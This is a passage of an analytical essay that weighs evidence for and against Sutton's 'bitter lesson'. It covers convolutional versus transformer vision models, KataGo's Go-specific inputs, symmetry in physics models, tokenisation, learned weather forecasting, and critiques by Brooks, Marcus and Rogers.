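Later work weakened the case for treating the 2020 result as a clean example of the bitter lesson, as many people had. The convolutional networks in the comparison were versions of ResNet, a design from 2015, and researchers soon produced better ones. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating distant parts of an image. The network scored 88.56 percent on ImageNet, against 88.55 for the best transformer of the 2020 paper, which was 2.3 times larger and had trained on 23 times as many images.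 *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised, purely convolutional network matched or beat transformers of similar size after training on a larger version of ImageNet.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, took the comparison much further with NFNet, a convolutional design from about the same time as the vision transformer, which they left unchanged. They trained it on about 4 billion images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and then briefly on ImageNet. They compared the results with published figures for transformers, estimating the compute those transformers would have needed on the same chips.

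| Network | Type | Estimated training cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% (90.4% with extra image variations) |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison is imperfect. The NFNet designers had optimised their network for this chip, the transformers had trained on about 3 billion images rather than 4 billion, and the convolutional runs used much less compute than the most compute-intensive transformer run. But the results show no sign that convolution had become a handicap, even with more than ten times as many images as when it seemed to lose in 2020. The earlier crossover point depended on which convolutional network Google's researchers had chosen. Smith and colleagues complain that many papers compare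 transformers with weak convolutional baselines, but they still conclude that their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs.

In 2021, Facebook researchers built ConViT, a transformer in which most layers start out behaving like convolutions but can move away from this during training. With 5 percent of the ImageNet training images, it reached about 48 percent accuracy, against 35 for an ordinary transformer of similar size. With all the images, it reached about 81 percent, against 80. The initial preference for convolution helped a great deal when data was scarce and did no harm with the full set, though 1.3 million images is small by the standards of the other experiments.

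Nobody understands either kind of network as a whole, but people can state exactly what convolution assumes. Keeping convolution has not clearly reduced accuracy at any scale in these tests.

### Go-specific inputs in KataGo

KataGo learns by the same kind of self-play as AlphaZero, but short hand-written routines also give its network some facts about the position. These include which groups of stones have only one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), which areas are safe even if their owner passes every turn, and which stones a player can capture in a ladder, a chain of forced threats that can run across the board.

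In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) measured the value of these inputs with ablations. He removed one technique at a time in separate training runs of about two days each and compared each result with the full program after the same amount of self-play.

| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Elo (full program: 1,329) | Extra training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-specific inputs and two small rules for ending games | Yes | 1,168 | 1.55 times |
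| Predicting the score and who will own each point | Yes | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Varying the depth of search between moves | No | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then deleting it from the training data | No | 1,276 | 1.25 times |

If the factors multiply, the two Go-specific techniques together cut the training needed by a factor of about 2.6, and the four general ones by about 3.6. These account for only part of KataGo's total saving in compute, which Wu estimates as fiftyfold compared with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu concludes that AlphaZero's success without Go-specific features is "far from obsoleting them".

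Ownership prediction is a good example of how knowledge of a task can speed up learning. Without it, a finished game gives the network only one fact to learn from, who won. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, it needs many games to learn that the corner caused the loss. When it also predicts who owns each point, the error shows up directly in that corner. The program never uses these predictions to choose a move, so they act only as a soft preference during training.

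The inputs are soft too, because the network can learn to ignore them. They should help less with more training but never become a handicap, apart from the small amount of compute they take. Wu's two-day runs were too short to test this. KataGo kept its hand-designed inputs as it grew, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that its later networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as Wu's 19-day run used. Keeping the inputs for that long suggests that they did no noticeable harm, but it doesn't show that they still helped.

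Some older figures fit the idea that larger networks benefit less from hand-designed aids. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reports that a small network predicted 36.8 percent of the moves in recorded games with a set of such aids and 33.5 percent without them, a loss of 3.3 points. Two years later, AlphaGo's much larger network lost only 1.3 points without its hand-designed features. The two sets of aids differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The most helpful single aid in the 2014 study, which added 1.8 points, was a hard constraint that made the network treat mirror images of a position alike, an assumption that is exactly true in Go.

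### Built-in symmetry in physics and chemistry

Exactly true assumptions are common in physics. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every such transformation g. Designers can guarantee this by restricting the operations inside the network, or they can use data augmentation, training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples to let it learn the symmetry. Since the assumption is true, the theory predicts no error floor for the symmetric network, and the question is how its lead over the augmented network changes with scale.

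Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared two networks on simulated collisions. Each network had to predict the next positions of three to ten rigid objects from their positions at two earlier moments. One was a standard transformer, and the other was as similar as possible but built so that rotating, translating or reflecting the input changed the prediction in exactly the same way. Training compute ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations.

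The symmetric transformer's error was about half that of the plain one at every budget. Both errors fell as power laws in compute, with exponents of 0.236 for the symmetric network and 0.268 for the plain one. On these fits, the plain network would need about 20 times as much compute to match the symmetric one at the bottom of the range and about 9 times as much at the top. If both trends continued, the errors would become equal near 10^27 operations, roughly a hundred times what Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of 2024. But the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the exponents may well be equal, in which case the plain network's error would never fall to the symmetric one's at the same compute.

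These figures count theoretical operations. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ by up to ten times in actual training time, and that their symmetric network used GPUs inefficiently because it consists of many small operations. Much of its lead could therefore disappear on real machines. Hooker warned about this kind of hardware effect, though better software could remove some of it.

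They also fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The symmetric network had a large advantage when data was scarce. Data augmentation removed this advantage, as long as the plain network could train on the same examples thousands of times.

### Conflicting results on molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in chemistry. They trained four network designs to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, a task that otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They used up to 34 million training examples and measured how fast the error fell with compute, expressed as the exponent γ. Halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, which gives the last column of the table.

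| Network | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.14 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Carries vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule turns | 0.26 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | Carries more detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | about 6 times |

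The curves move apart here, so the compute multiplier in favour of the symmetric designs grows with scale. The designs ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured GPU-hours instead of theoretical operations. They conclude, contrary to the usual reading of Sutton, that designers should not leave a network to learn symmetry on its own, especially at scale. They have no theory that explains such a large effect. Rotations account for only three of the roughly 3n numbers that describe the positions of n atoms, so removing them should simplify the problem only slightly.

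The four networks differ in much more than symmetry, so it is hard to say what changed the exponent. A comparison within one design gives better evidence. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let eSEN use more detailed geometric quantities, its exponent improved. The plain network may also have been a weak baseline. Its error increased as they added layers, and they left out ordinary transformers because these were unstable in their tests. All the networks had to fit on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

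Plain networks have sometimes done better in other work on molecules and materials. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a transformer with no built-in rotational symmetry, on several large datasets. They report that it can be more accurate and faster to run than networks that obey the symmetry exactly, although it often needs more passes through the data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not include PET, so their exponents may describe one weak plain network rather than plain networks in general.

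The best-known system to drop built-in symmetry is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. AlphaFold 2 had a hand-designed module that handled rotations exactly. In 2024 DeepMind replaced it with a network that works on raw atom coordinates, and trained the network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the structures. Brehmer and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, along with a system that generates molecular shapes, as influential work that found no benefit from symmetric designs. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate overall than AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping symmetry. In one benchmark, 4.4 percent of AlphaFold 3's small-molecule predictions contained a part that was the mirror image of the correct one.

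### Which symmetries a network can learn

Even the plain networks keep some hard constraints. To explain why, Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would have to be trained on to learn each symmetry. They assume that a prediction changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the length of a chemical bond.

- For reflection through a point, two copies are enough.
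- For rotation, the copies must cover a sphere with a radius of about 4 ångströms. Its surface is 4π × 4² square ångströms, and dividing by 0.1² gives about 20,000 copies, which is practical with a large dataset.
- For translation, a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide would need (10/0.1)³ copies, or a million, and what the network learned would not carry over to other positions.
- For the order in which the atoms are listed, 30 neighbours give 30! orderings, or about 10^32.

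This is why modern designs almost always build in translation and ordering and differ only on rotation. It also shows that the compute multiplier depends heavily on which assumption a designer drops. A network without built-in rotation needs more training, but a network that had to learn that atom order doesn't matter would fail however much compute it had.

Energy conservation is another hard constraint, and the computation it adds is easier to measure. Most of these networks predict a molecule's energy and derive the forces from its slope, which guarantees that a simulation conserves energy. According to Bigi and colleagues, a network that predicts the forces directly runs 2 to 3 times faster but loses this guarantee. They recommend using directly predicted forces for most steps of a simulation and energy-derived forces for the rest, which recovers reliable results.

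### A true assumption with a false approximation

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a symmetric network can have an error floor even though its symmetry is exact. Such a network describes the surroundings of each atom in terms of angular patterns, from simple ones such as "more atoms on this side" to finely detailed ones. The computation needed to combine these patterns rises steeply with their level of detail, or order, so designers set a maximum order, rarely above 4. Some quantities that chemists want to predict need order 6, so designers try to build the detailed patterns by multiplying simple ones.

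This fails when the simple patterns vanish. If an atom has six neighbours placed symmetrically above, below and on four sides, every pattern of order 1, 2 or 3 cancels out, so there is nothing to multiply. If the neighbours are close to this arrangement, the simple patterns are tiny but not zero, and the network needs extreme weights to use them.

Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold crystals whose atoms were slightly displaced, fitting each network to a single structure of 64 atoms and testing it on 99 others. The truncated symmetric networks could not fit the training structure for parts of the target whose order was too high even for products of simple patterns. For parts they could reach only through products, they fitted the training structure but often did no better on new ones than a guess of zero. They did well only on the parts they represented directly. PET has no such cut-off,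 and in the team's other tests, on several molecular properties, making it larger reduced both its overall error and the error from breaking the symmetry.

So a designer can start from an exactly true assumption and still build in a false one to make the calculation feasible. A symmetric network without the cut-off would have no floor, and Abbott and colleagues found that one with enough detail did well on the gold crystals even at a small size. The practical choice is therefore between using the extra compute that detail requires and letting a general network learn the symmetry approximately.

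Attempts to teach symmetry as a soft preference have given mixed results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network with an added penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. The network learned more from each example, but each example took six times as much compute. The compute exponent stayed at about 0.14, so the penalty made training less efficient when fresh data was plentiful.

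*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports that a transformer performed better when its training objective encouraged its internal representation to respond consistently to rotation. With little data, its error on forces was 255 units, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with ordinary data augmentation, and its error on energy was about half as large. With 4 million molecules, the two had about the same energy error, but the advantage on forces remained. Both transformers had only 14 million weights, so neither result is much evidence about large scales.

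### Fixed and learned segmentation of text

Before a language model trains on text, a hand-designed program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual method starts with single bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, and merges it into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 units or more. Designers chose this procedure and can list every token it produces, so the tokeniser is one of the few parts of a language model that people fully understand.

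A fixed vocabulary strictly limits where the text can be cut, but it loses no information, because the original text can be rebuilt from the tokens. In principle, then, it should not create a floor. A model receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens and has to learn its spelling indirectly, which is one reason language models have made mistakes when counting letters. But an English token covers about four letters on average, so the model processes a sequence about a quarter as long. Tokenisation has lasted partly because this makes better use of compute.

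Researchers who simply removed the tokeniser lost the benefit of shorter sequences. In 2021 a Google team trained ByT5 directly on bytes. It was competitive with a similar model that used tokens and handled misspelled text better, but it was slower to run. Later designs try to shorten the sequence in other ways.

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from December 2024, groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small separate model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts wherever that prediction becomes uncertain, often at the start of a word, which is harder to guess than the ending. The main model then spends more computation on text that is hard to predict. In Meta's comparisons at equal training compute, with up to 8 billion weights and 4 trillion bytes of text, it matched token-based models or did slightly better, and it was roughly twice as good on a test of spelling and letter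 manipulation. But people still chose the rule for dividing the text, so this replaced one hand-designed scheme with a more flexible one.

Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu went further in 2025 with H-Net, which learns where to cut text as part of its main training. They compared it with a token-based transformer that used the same compute and data. A version that groups bytes into chunks, and then groups the chunks, started out behind but overtook the token-based model after about 30 billion bytes of training text, and the gap kept widening. By the end it did as well on standard tests as a token-based model twice its size. Its advantage was larger for Chinese and for computer code, where the usual rules for tokens fit less well.

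This is one of the clearest crossings in the experiments on built-in structure, because the researchers saw both sides of it in a single comparison. The main limit is that the models had only around a billion weights, far fewer than the leading language models. The learned boundaries often fall between words or phrases, and anyone can see them by printing the text with the cuts marked. But people can't say in advance where the model will cut a new sentence, as they always can with a fixed vocabulary.

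## Whether human knowledge was removed or moved into data and architecture

H-Net learned where to cut text, but it learned from text that people had written. Several of Sutton's critics make the same point about the bitter lesson's winning systems in general. They accept that these systems beat hand-written rules and features, but argue that the winners contained no less human knowledge, because people had put it into the training data, the labels and the design of the network instead.

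### Labels, architecture and total cost

Brooks's first example is convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He says that making a network learn this would increase the compute needed for training by "many orders of magnitude". Vision transformers, which appeared the next year, are a partial test of his claim, and they don't support it. With 300 million training images, they needed less compute than the convolutional networks of the time. But a vision transformer still applies the same weights to every patch of an image, so it keeps part of the built-in assumption. A network with separate weights for every position would be a fairer test, and it might well need as much compute as Brooks expected.

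Brooks describes a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in very different light. The network has only pixel values, and tens of millions of images are too few for it to learn how these relate to real colours. Developers could collect and label many more images, but Brooks considers this as much a way of building in human knowledge as writing a colour-correcting stage by hand. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that the human work has gone away. His example is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers who taped the sign had used an optimisation program to find where tape would fool the network.

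ImageNet's builders paid about 49,000 online workers to help label some 14 million images. The workers had to recognise what was in a picture, but nobody had to explain how to recognise it. David Lowe, by contrast, had to write down every step of a procedure when he designed SIFT. This difference matters more to the effort of understanding a system than the amount of human knowledge the system uses. A worker who labels a photograph "beagle" adds knowledge to the system without adding a component that an engineer could later inspect.

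Brooks then argues that people have to design a suitable network and training method for most problems. This was a fair description in 2019, but it is now weaker than his other points because developers use much the same transformer for text, images and sound.

Finally, Brooks wants the comparison to cover the total cost of a solution. He includes large training runs, which few universities can afford, the electricity, and the work of designing special chips, which tie their owners to one kind of network. He says the computers in self-driving cars need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. On this accounting, every successful system so far has needed a lot of human ingenuity. Brooks shows that Sutton's comparison omits some costs, but he doesn't add up the costs for any pair of systems, so he doesn't show how a complete comparison would turn out.

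A complete comparison could also change the estimated cost of using components that people understand. Nobody can look inside an opaque component to find a fault, so its owners may have to spend more on testing, monitoring and repair. Elo ratings and error rates don't include that work.

### What people built into AlphaZero

A year before Sutton's essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, examined what looked like the best case for learning without human knowledge. DeepMind had written that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus treats a system's abilities as a function of four things:

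cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. The DeepMind team had acknowledged building in the rules, grid and symmetries. Marcus adds tree search and convolution, neither of which the program learned. He also notes that the 17 authors included a European Go champion and that ten of them had worked on the paper that introduced AlphaGo.

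Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, no tricks for exploiting symmetry and no tree search, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus assumes that it could not have learned to play Go at the highest level, and infers that some of AlphaGo's strength came from the extra structure. The inference is sound enough, since AlphaGo Zero lost over 2,000 rating points when its network played without search. He also suspects that DeepMind tried such a system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he has no evidence for that.

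The most valuable component that Marcus found in AlphaZero is search, which Sutton wants people to build in, so Marcus's audit refutes DeepMind's "blank slate" description much more clearly than it refutes the bitter lesson. Marcus and Sutton disagree about what else to build in. Marcus proposes ten candidates, including representations of objects, sets and places, and a notion of causality, while Sutton argues that researchers should stop building in simple ideas of space and objects. AlphaZero provides no evidence about these ten, and Marcus admits that his case for adding knowledge is weaker than his case against DeepMind's description. He expects open-ended tasks to need more built-in structure than board games do.

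Later programs removed several of the items he found. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of how a game unfolds instead of searching with the rules, and played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero. Leela's developers replaced convolution with a transformer, and reported that the new network was nearly 300 Elo stronger than the old one when both played without search.

In 2024 another DeepMind team removed the search as well. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to estimate how good a move is in a given chess position. The program scores each legal move separately and plays the best one, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in online blitz games against people, which is grandmaster level but well below AlphaZero with its search. The training data consisted of about 15 billion move evaluations that Stockfish 16 had produced by searching.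 In effect, the team moved search, which people understand completely, into the data, and got a network that nobody can explain and that plays worse than Stockfish.

People can explain everything in the audit, including the rules, the symmetries, the tree search and the assumption behind convolution. So knowledge that moved into a system's architecture, unlike knowledge that moved into data, often stayed hand-designed and understood.

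### Human text

In her ICLR essay, Anna Rogers notes that Sutton's bitter lesson is about the knowledge of researchers who build AI systems, which leaves a "loophole" for the knowledge of the people who wrote the training data. For Llama-3 8B, that data was 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to read them.

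Rogers thinks people drew the wrong conclusions about language from chess and Go. A game program can generate as many games as it has compute for, its developers can choose which positions it learns from, and every result is equally reliable. Language models need text that people have written, so their developers are limited to what exists, and the quality of that text depends on why its author wrote it. She doesn't think model-generated text solves the problem, because the models that generate it also learned from human text. She concludes that scaling made language systems depend more on handcrafted knowledge. If Sutton is right in general, this dependence should be a critical weakness.

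Rogers also describes how developers now choose data by training models on different mixtures of text and keeping the mixture that does best on tests selected in advance. Researchers might once have written hundreds of patterns by hand, she says, but developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Her other example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had exclusive access to the data when it reported its results, and the benchmark's creators had not disclosed this. Rogers takes this as a sign that even a leading company thought task-specific human knowledge was the best way to improve a system. Her reading is speculative, since she has no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and she notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without access.

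"Handcrafted" describes the selected data much better than the bulk of the text. Someone who explains on a forum how to mend a bicycle is passing on human knowledge but isn't deciding what a network will learn from it. Rogers herself says that researchers lost control as the data grew. Common patterns get into the system no matter which text developers choose, but rare ones may not, and nobody knows which are missing, so developers fix failures as they find them. On her account, then, language models contain a great deal of human knowledge, but their developers can't say exactly what it is.

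### Whether imitation is a dead end or a start

Sutton accepts much of this. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation and are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". But while Rogers thinks progress in language will always need better human contributions, Sutton expects language models to run out of human text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and observing what happens. The language models' defeat would then be another example of the bitter lesson.

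In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation but will eventually be held back by what people have written. He also recalled a recent post in which he had reduced the lesson to 26 words. He remembered writing that AI researchers should not be distracted by human knowledge and should focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that these methods can be as sophisticated as anyone likes.

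Sutton rejected synthetic data as "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any program people write to imitate it. Javed, his former student, thinks human expertise is still the bottleneck, because engineers at the AI companies are needed to produce synthetic data and decide which of it is good.

This is still a forecast. No system that learns only from its own experience has matched language models at the things they do well. Sutton also has a commercial interest in the forecast being right. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he and Javed have founded a company to build such agents. Marcus counted the 2025 interview as a conversion by "the patron saint of scaling", but Sutton never claimed in the original essay that making existing models bigger would be enough.

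Patel asked Sutton why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle prevents this, but that in practice it has always turned out badly, because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He called this explanation speculation, and the AlphaGo series doesn't support it very well. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still came within 327 points of AlphaGo Zero.

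Replying in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuels. The supply is limited, but an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Patel points out that the models that reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad had practised on problems with checkable answers, and argues that they could not have learned from this practice without first training on human text. He concedes that a method that starts from nothing will probably win in the end, but he thinks human data merely stops helping much at large scale, rather than becoming harmful.

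A model needs some early successes to learn from reward. Even random moves in Go lead to a finished game with a winner, so a new network learns something from its first game. But if a network with random weights has to give a four-token answer to a mathematics question, with 100,000 possibilities for each token, it will be right about once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take around 3,000 years. This is close to the worst case, because easier questions at the start would reduce the problem. Learning from text first makes correct answers common enough to reinforce. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in 2025 with R1-Zero, a model trained on text and then rewarded for correct answers in the right format, without being shown any worked solutions in this second stage. Its score on an American mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to over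 70.

This result supports Patel and weakens Rogers's contrast between games and text. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, a model can generate useful data for itself. But R1-Zero still started from human text, and nobody has trained a comparable system without it.

In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, the researcher Andrew Trask tries to estimate how much computation models save by learning from human text. He suggests that evolution may have used more than 10⁵⁰ operations to produce human abilities, counting the neural activity of every organism involved, while current models use about 10²⁶ in training. On these figures, text gives a model the results of perhaps 10²⁴ times as much computation as its training used. Trask gives no source for the figures. The comparison also assumes that learning from experience would mean repeating evolution,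 most of which was not directed at intelligence. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess in hours without repeating centuries of human play. Still, human text does work like stored computation, which a comparison of training compute alone leaves out.

### Weather models that learned from physics

Weather forecasting is a good test of the objection because the knowledge in the older systems is explicit in the physics equations they solve. Since 2022, several learned models have competed with those systems without using the equations.

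DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, is a network with about 37 million weights. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, then repeats the step on its own predictions until it has a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one Google chip, while the European forecasting centre's main forecast takes about an hour on a computer with over 11,000 processor cores. In DeepMind's comparison, GraphCast was more accurate on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. On the pressure pattern that forecasters use most, its error was roughly 7 to 14 percent lower.

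GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre produced with its own physics model. The centre needed the model because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave many gaps. It runs the model forward for a few hours and then corrects the result using the observations. For one temperature at one place, the correction is

estimate = f + K × (o − f), where K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

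Here f is the forecast, o is the observation, and σ_f and σ_o are their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 degrees with a typical error of 1, and the observation is 12 degrees with a typical error of 2, then K is 0.2 and the estimate is 10.4 degrees. The real calculation adjusts millions of values together, so an observation in one place also corrects the forecast for nearby places. Where there are few observations, the record is mostly the physics model's output.

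GraphCast's developers left the physics equations out of the network, but they trained it on data that people had made with those equations. The training targets were physics forecasts corrected with real observations. These are more accurate than the forecasts alone, which is how the learned model could outperform the physics model. GraphCast also needs the current state of the atmosphere to start from, and forecasters produce that in the same way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model as a regular service in February 2025 and kept the physics model running beside it.

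Researchers at the centre have also tried removing the physics from the data. In late 2024 they reported that GraphDOP, a network trained only on observations, could make useful forecasts up to about five days ahead. So a network can learn a fair amount about weather without the equations. GraphDOP's range is shorter than GraphCast's, which suggests that the physics-based data helps a lot, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to measure how much.

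People's understanding of the physics model did not carry over to the networks. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Physics models reproduce this growth, and meteorologists can explain why. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei that was also trained on ERA5, by starting it from very slightly different states. The differences grew too slowly, so anyone relying on the model would have wrongly concluded that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted.

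### What the objection does to the cost argument

| Where people put the knowledge | Who specified it | Whether people understand the resulting component |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search and game rules | Designers | Yes |
| Convolution | Designers | The assumption, but not the learned filters |
| Image labels | Designers chose the categories, and workers labelled examples | No |
| Text for language models | Nobody, apart from selection of the text | No |
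| ERA5 for weather models | Scientists wrote the equations behind the data | The equations, but not the network |

The critics are right that the winning systems contain human knowledge, and probably more of it than the losing ones did. PUFF had 55 rules, while a language model has learned from trillions of words. Sutton's explanation needs a correction, because having human knowledge can't be why the older systems lost if both sides had it. A better explanation is that the older systems could use only what someone had managed to write down as a rule or feature, while the newer ones could also learn from examples nobody had explained.

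This somewhat strengthens the argument that understanding has a high cost, because it attributes the problem to explicit, inspectable components. It still doesn't separate the effect of designing components by hand from the effect of understanding them.

The source of the knowledge also doesn't change the measured gaps in performance. The deep network that replaced Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition made a third fewer errors, even though people had transcribed the recordings it learned from. Those transcripts don't make the network easier to inspect, so someone who wants a component that engineers can inspect still has to accept more errors or find a way to avoid them.

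The objection affects the compute multiplier more. GraphCast takes far less compute to run than a physics model, but its developers needed decades of weather data that a physics model had already produced. Similarly, the chess network without search depended on Stockfish's searches. If we count only the compute used to train and run the opaque system, it looks more efficient than it is, and we overestimate how much extra compute an understood system needs.

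## Tasks on which hand-built components kept an advantage

Sutton introduces chess, Go, speech and vision as "some of the most prominent" examples of researchers learning the bitter lesson late. He chose them because general methods had won there. The four cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. If general methods ended up ahead on 40 percent of tasks, four tasks drawn at random would all fit the pattern only about 3 times in 100 (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). But someone looking for four examples that fit would find them whether the true share was 40 percent or 90.

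A fair sample would start from a list of topics drawn up before anyone knew the results, such as those of a large AI conference in 1980, and record which kind of system leads on each one today. It would include tasks on which knowledge-based programs still lead, tasks that nobody has solved, and tasks that people no longer think of as AI. For example, early researchers worked on symbolic algebra, route finding and scheduling, and hand-written programs now do much of this work so well that few people try to replace them. Histories of AI breakthroughs leave these tasks out, which makes general methods look more successful than they have been.

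It could also be a mistake to count these tasks as evidence against the bitter lesson, because general methods may win on them later. Sutton claimed that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, so no current exception can refute him.

### Marcus on open-ended tasks

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that Sutton's examples are all closed-ended. A game has fixed rules, and an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Open-ended problems include common-sense reasoning, interpreting a news story, and improvising an air filter on a damaged spacecraft, as the Apollo 13 crew had to do.

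Marcus's evidence came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". For a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus called such ability "pointillistic", meaning that a system gets many cases right but fails unpredictably on similar ones. He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

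He also described a small experiment that shows one way this can happen. A simple neural network learned to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that all ended in 0. It then copied new numbers ending in 0 correctly, but typically turned 0011 into 0010. In this network, training changes the weights on an input only when that input isn't zero, so the network never learned to use the last digit, and more examples ending in 0 would not have helped. A person sees at once that the rule for the first digit also applies to the last, and a designer could build that in by making all positions share weights, much as convolution does.

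Marcus's prediction has not held up well. Today's chatbots easily answer questions like the ones about the frogs and the dry cleaning, mainly because their developers scaled up training on text and practice problems, without building in the explicit models he thought necessary. Performance is still uneven. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely win this card game a few months earlier but now win over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. Epoch AI let models play another card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice, and all scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21.

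These weaknesses would be exceptions to the bitter lesson only if a hand-built system did better, and on open-ended language tasks none does. Doug Lenat spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a program, and no system built from that work rivals a language model in conversation. Marcus's distinction between closed and open tasks is therefore better evidence of where all AI systems struggle than of where understood components have an advantage.

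### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3, the leading language model that year, solved none. The hand-written program led for about four years, until a version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent in December 2024, though at very high cost.

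ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists purpose-built contest entries separately from general models because contestants had a tight compute limit. One contest allowed $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, while ARC Prize allows general models on the leaderboard to cost up to $10,000 to run. Designing a system for the puzzles makes more sense when compute is scarce.

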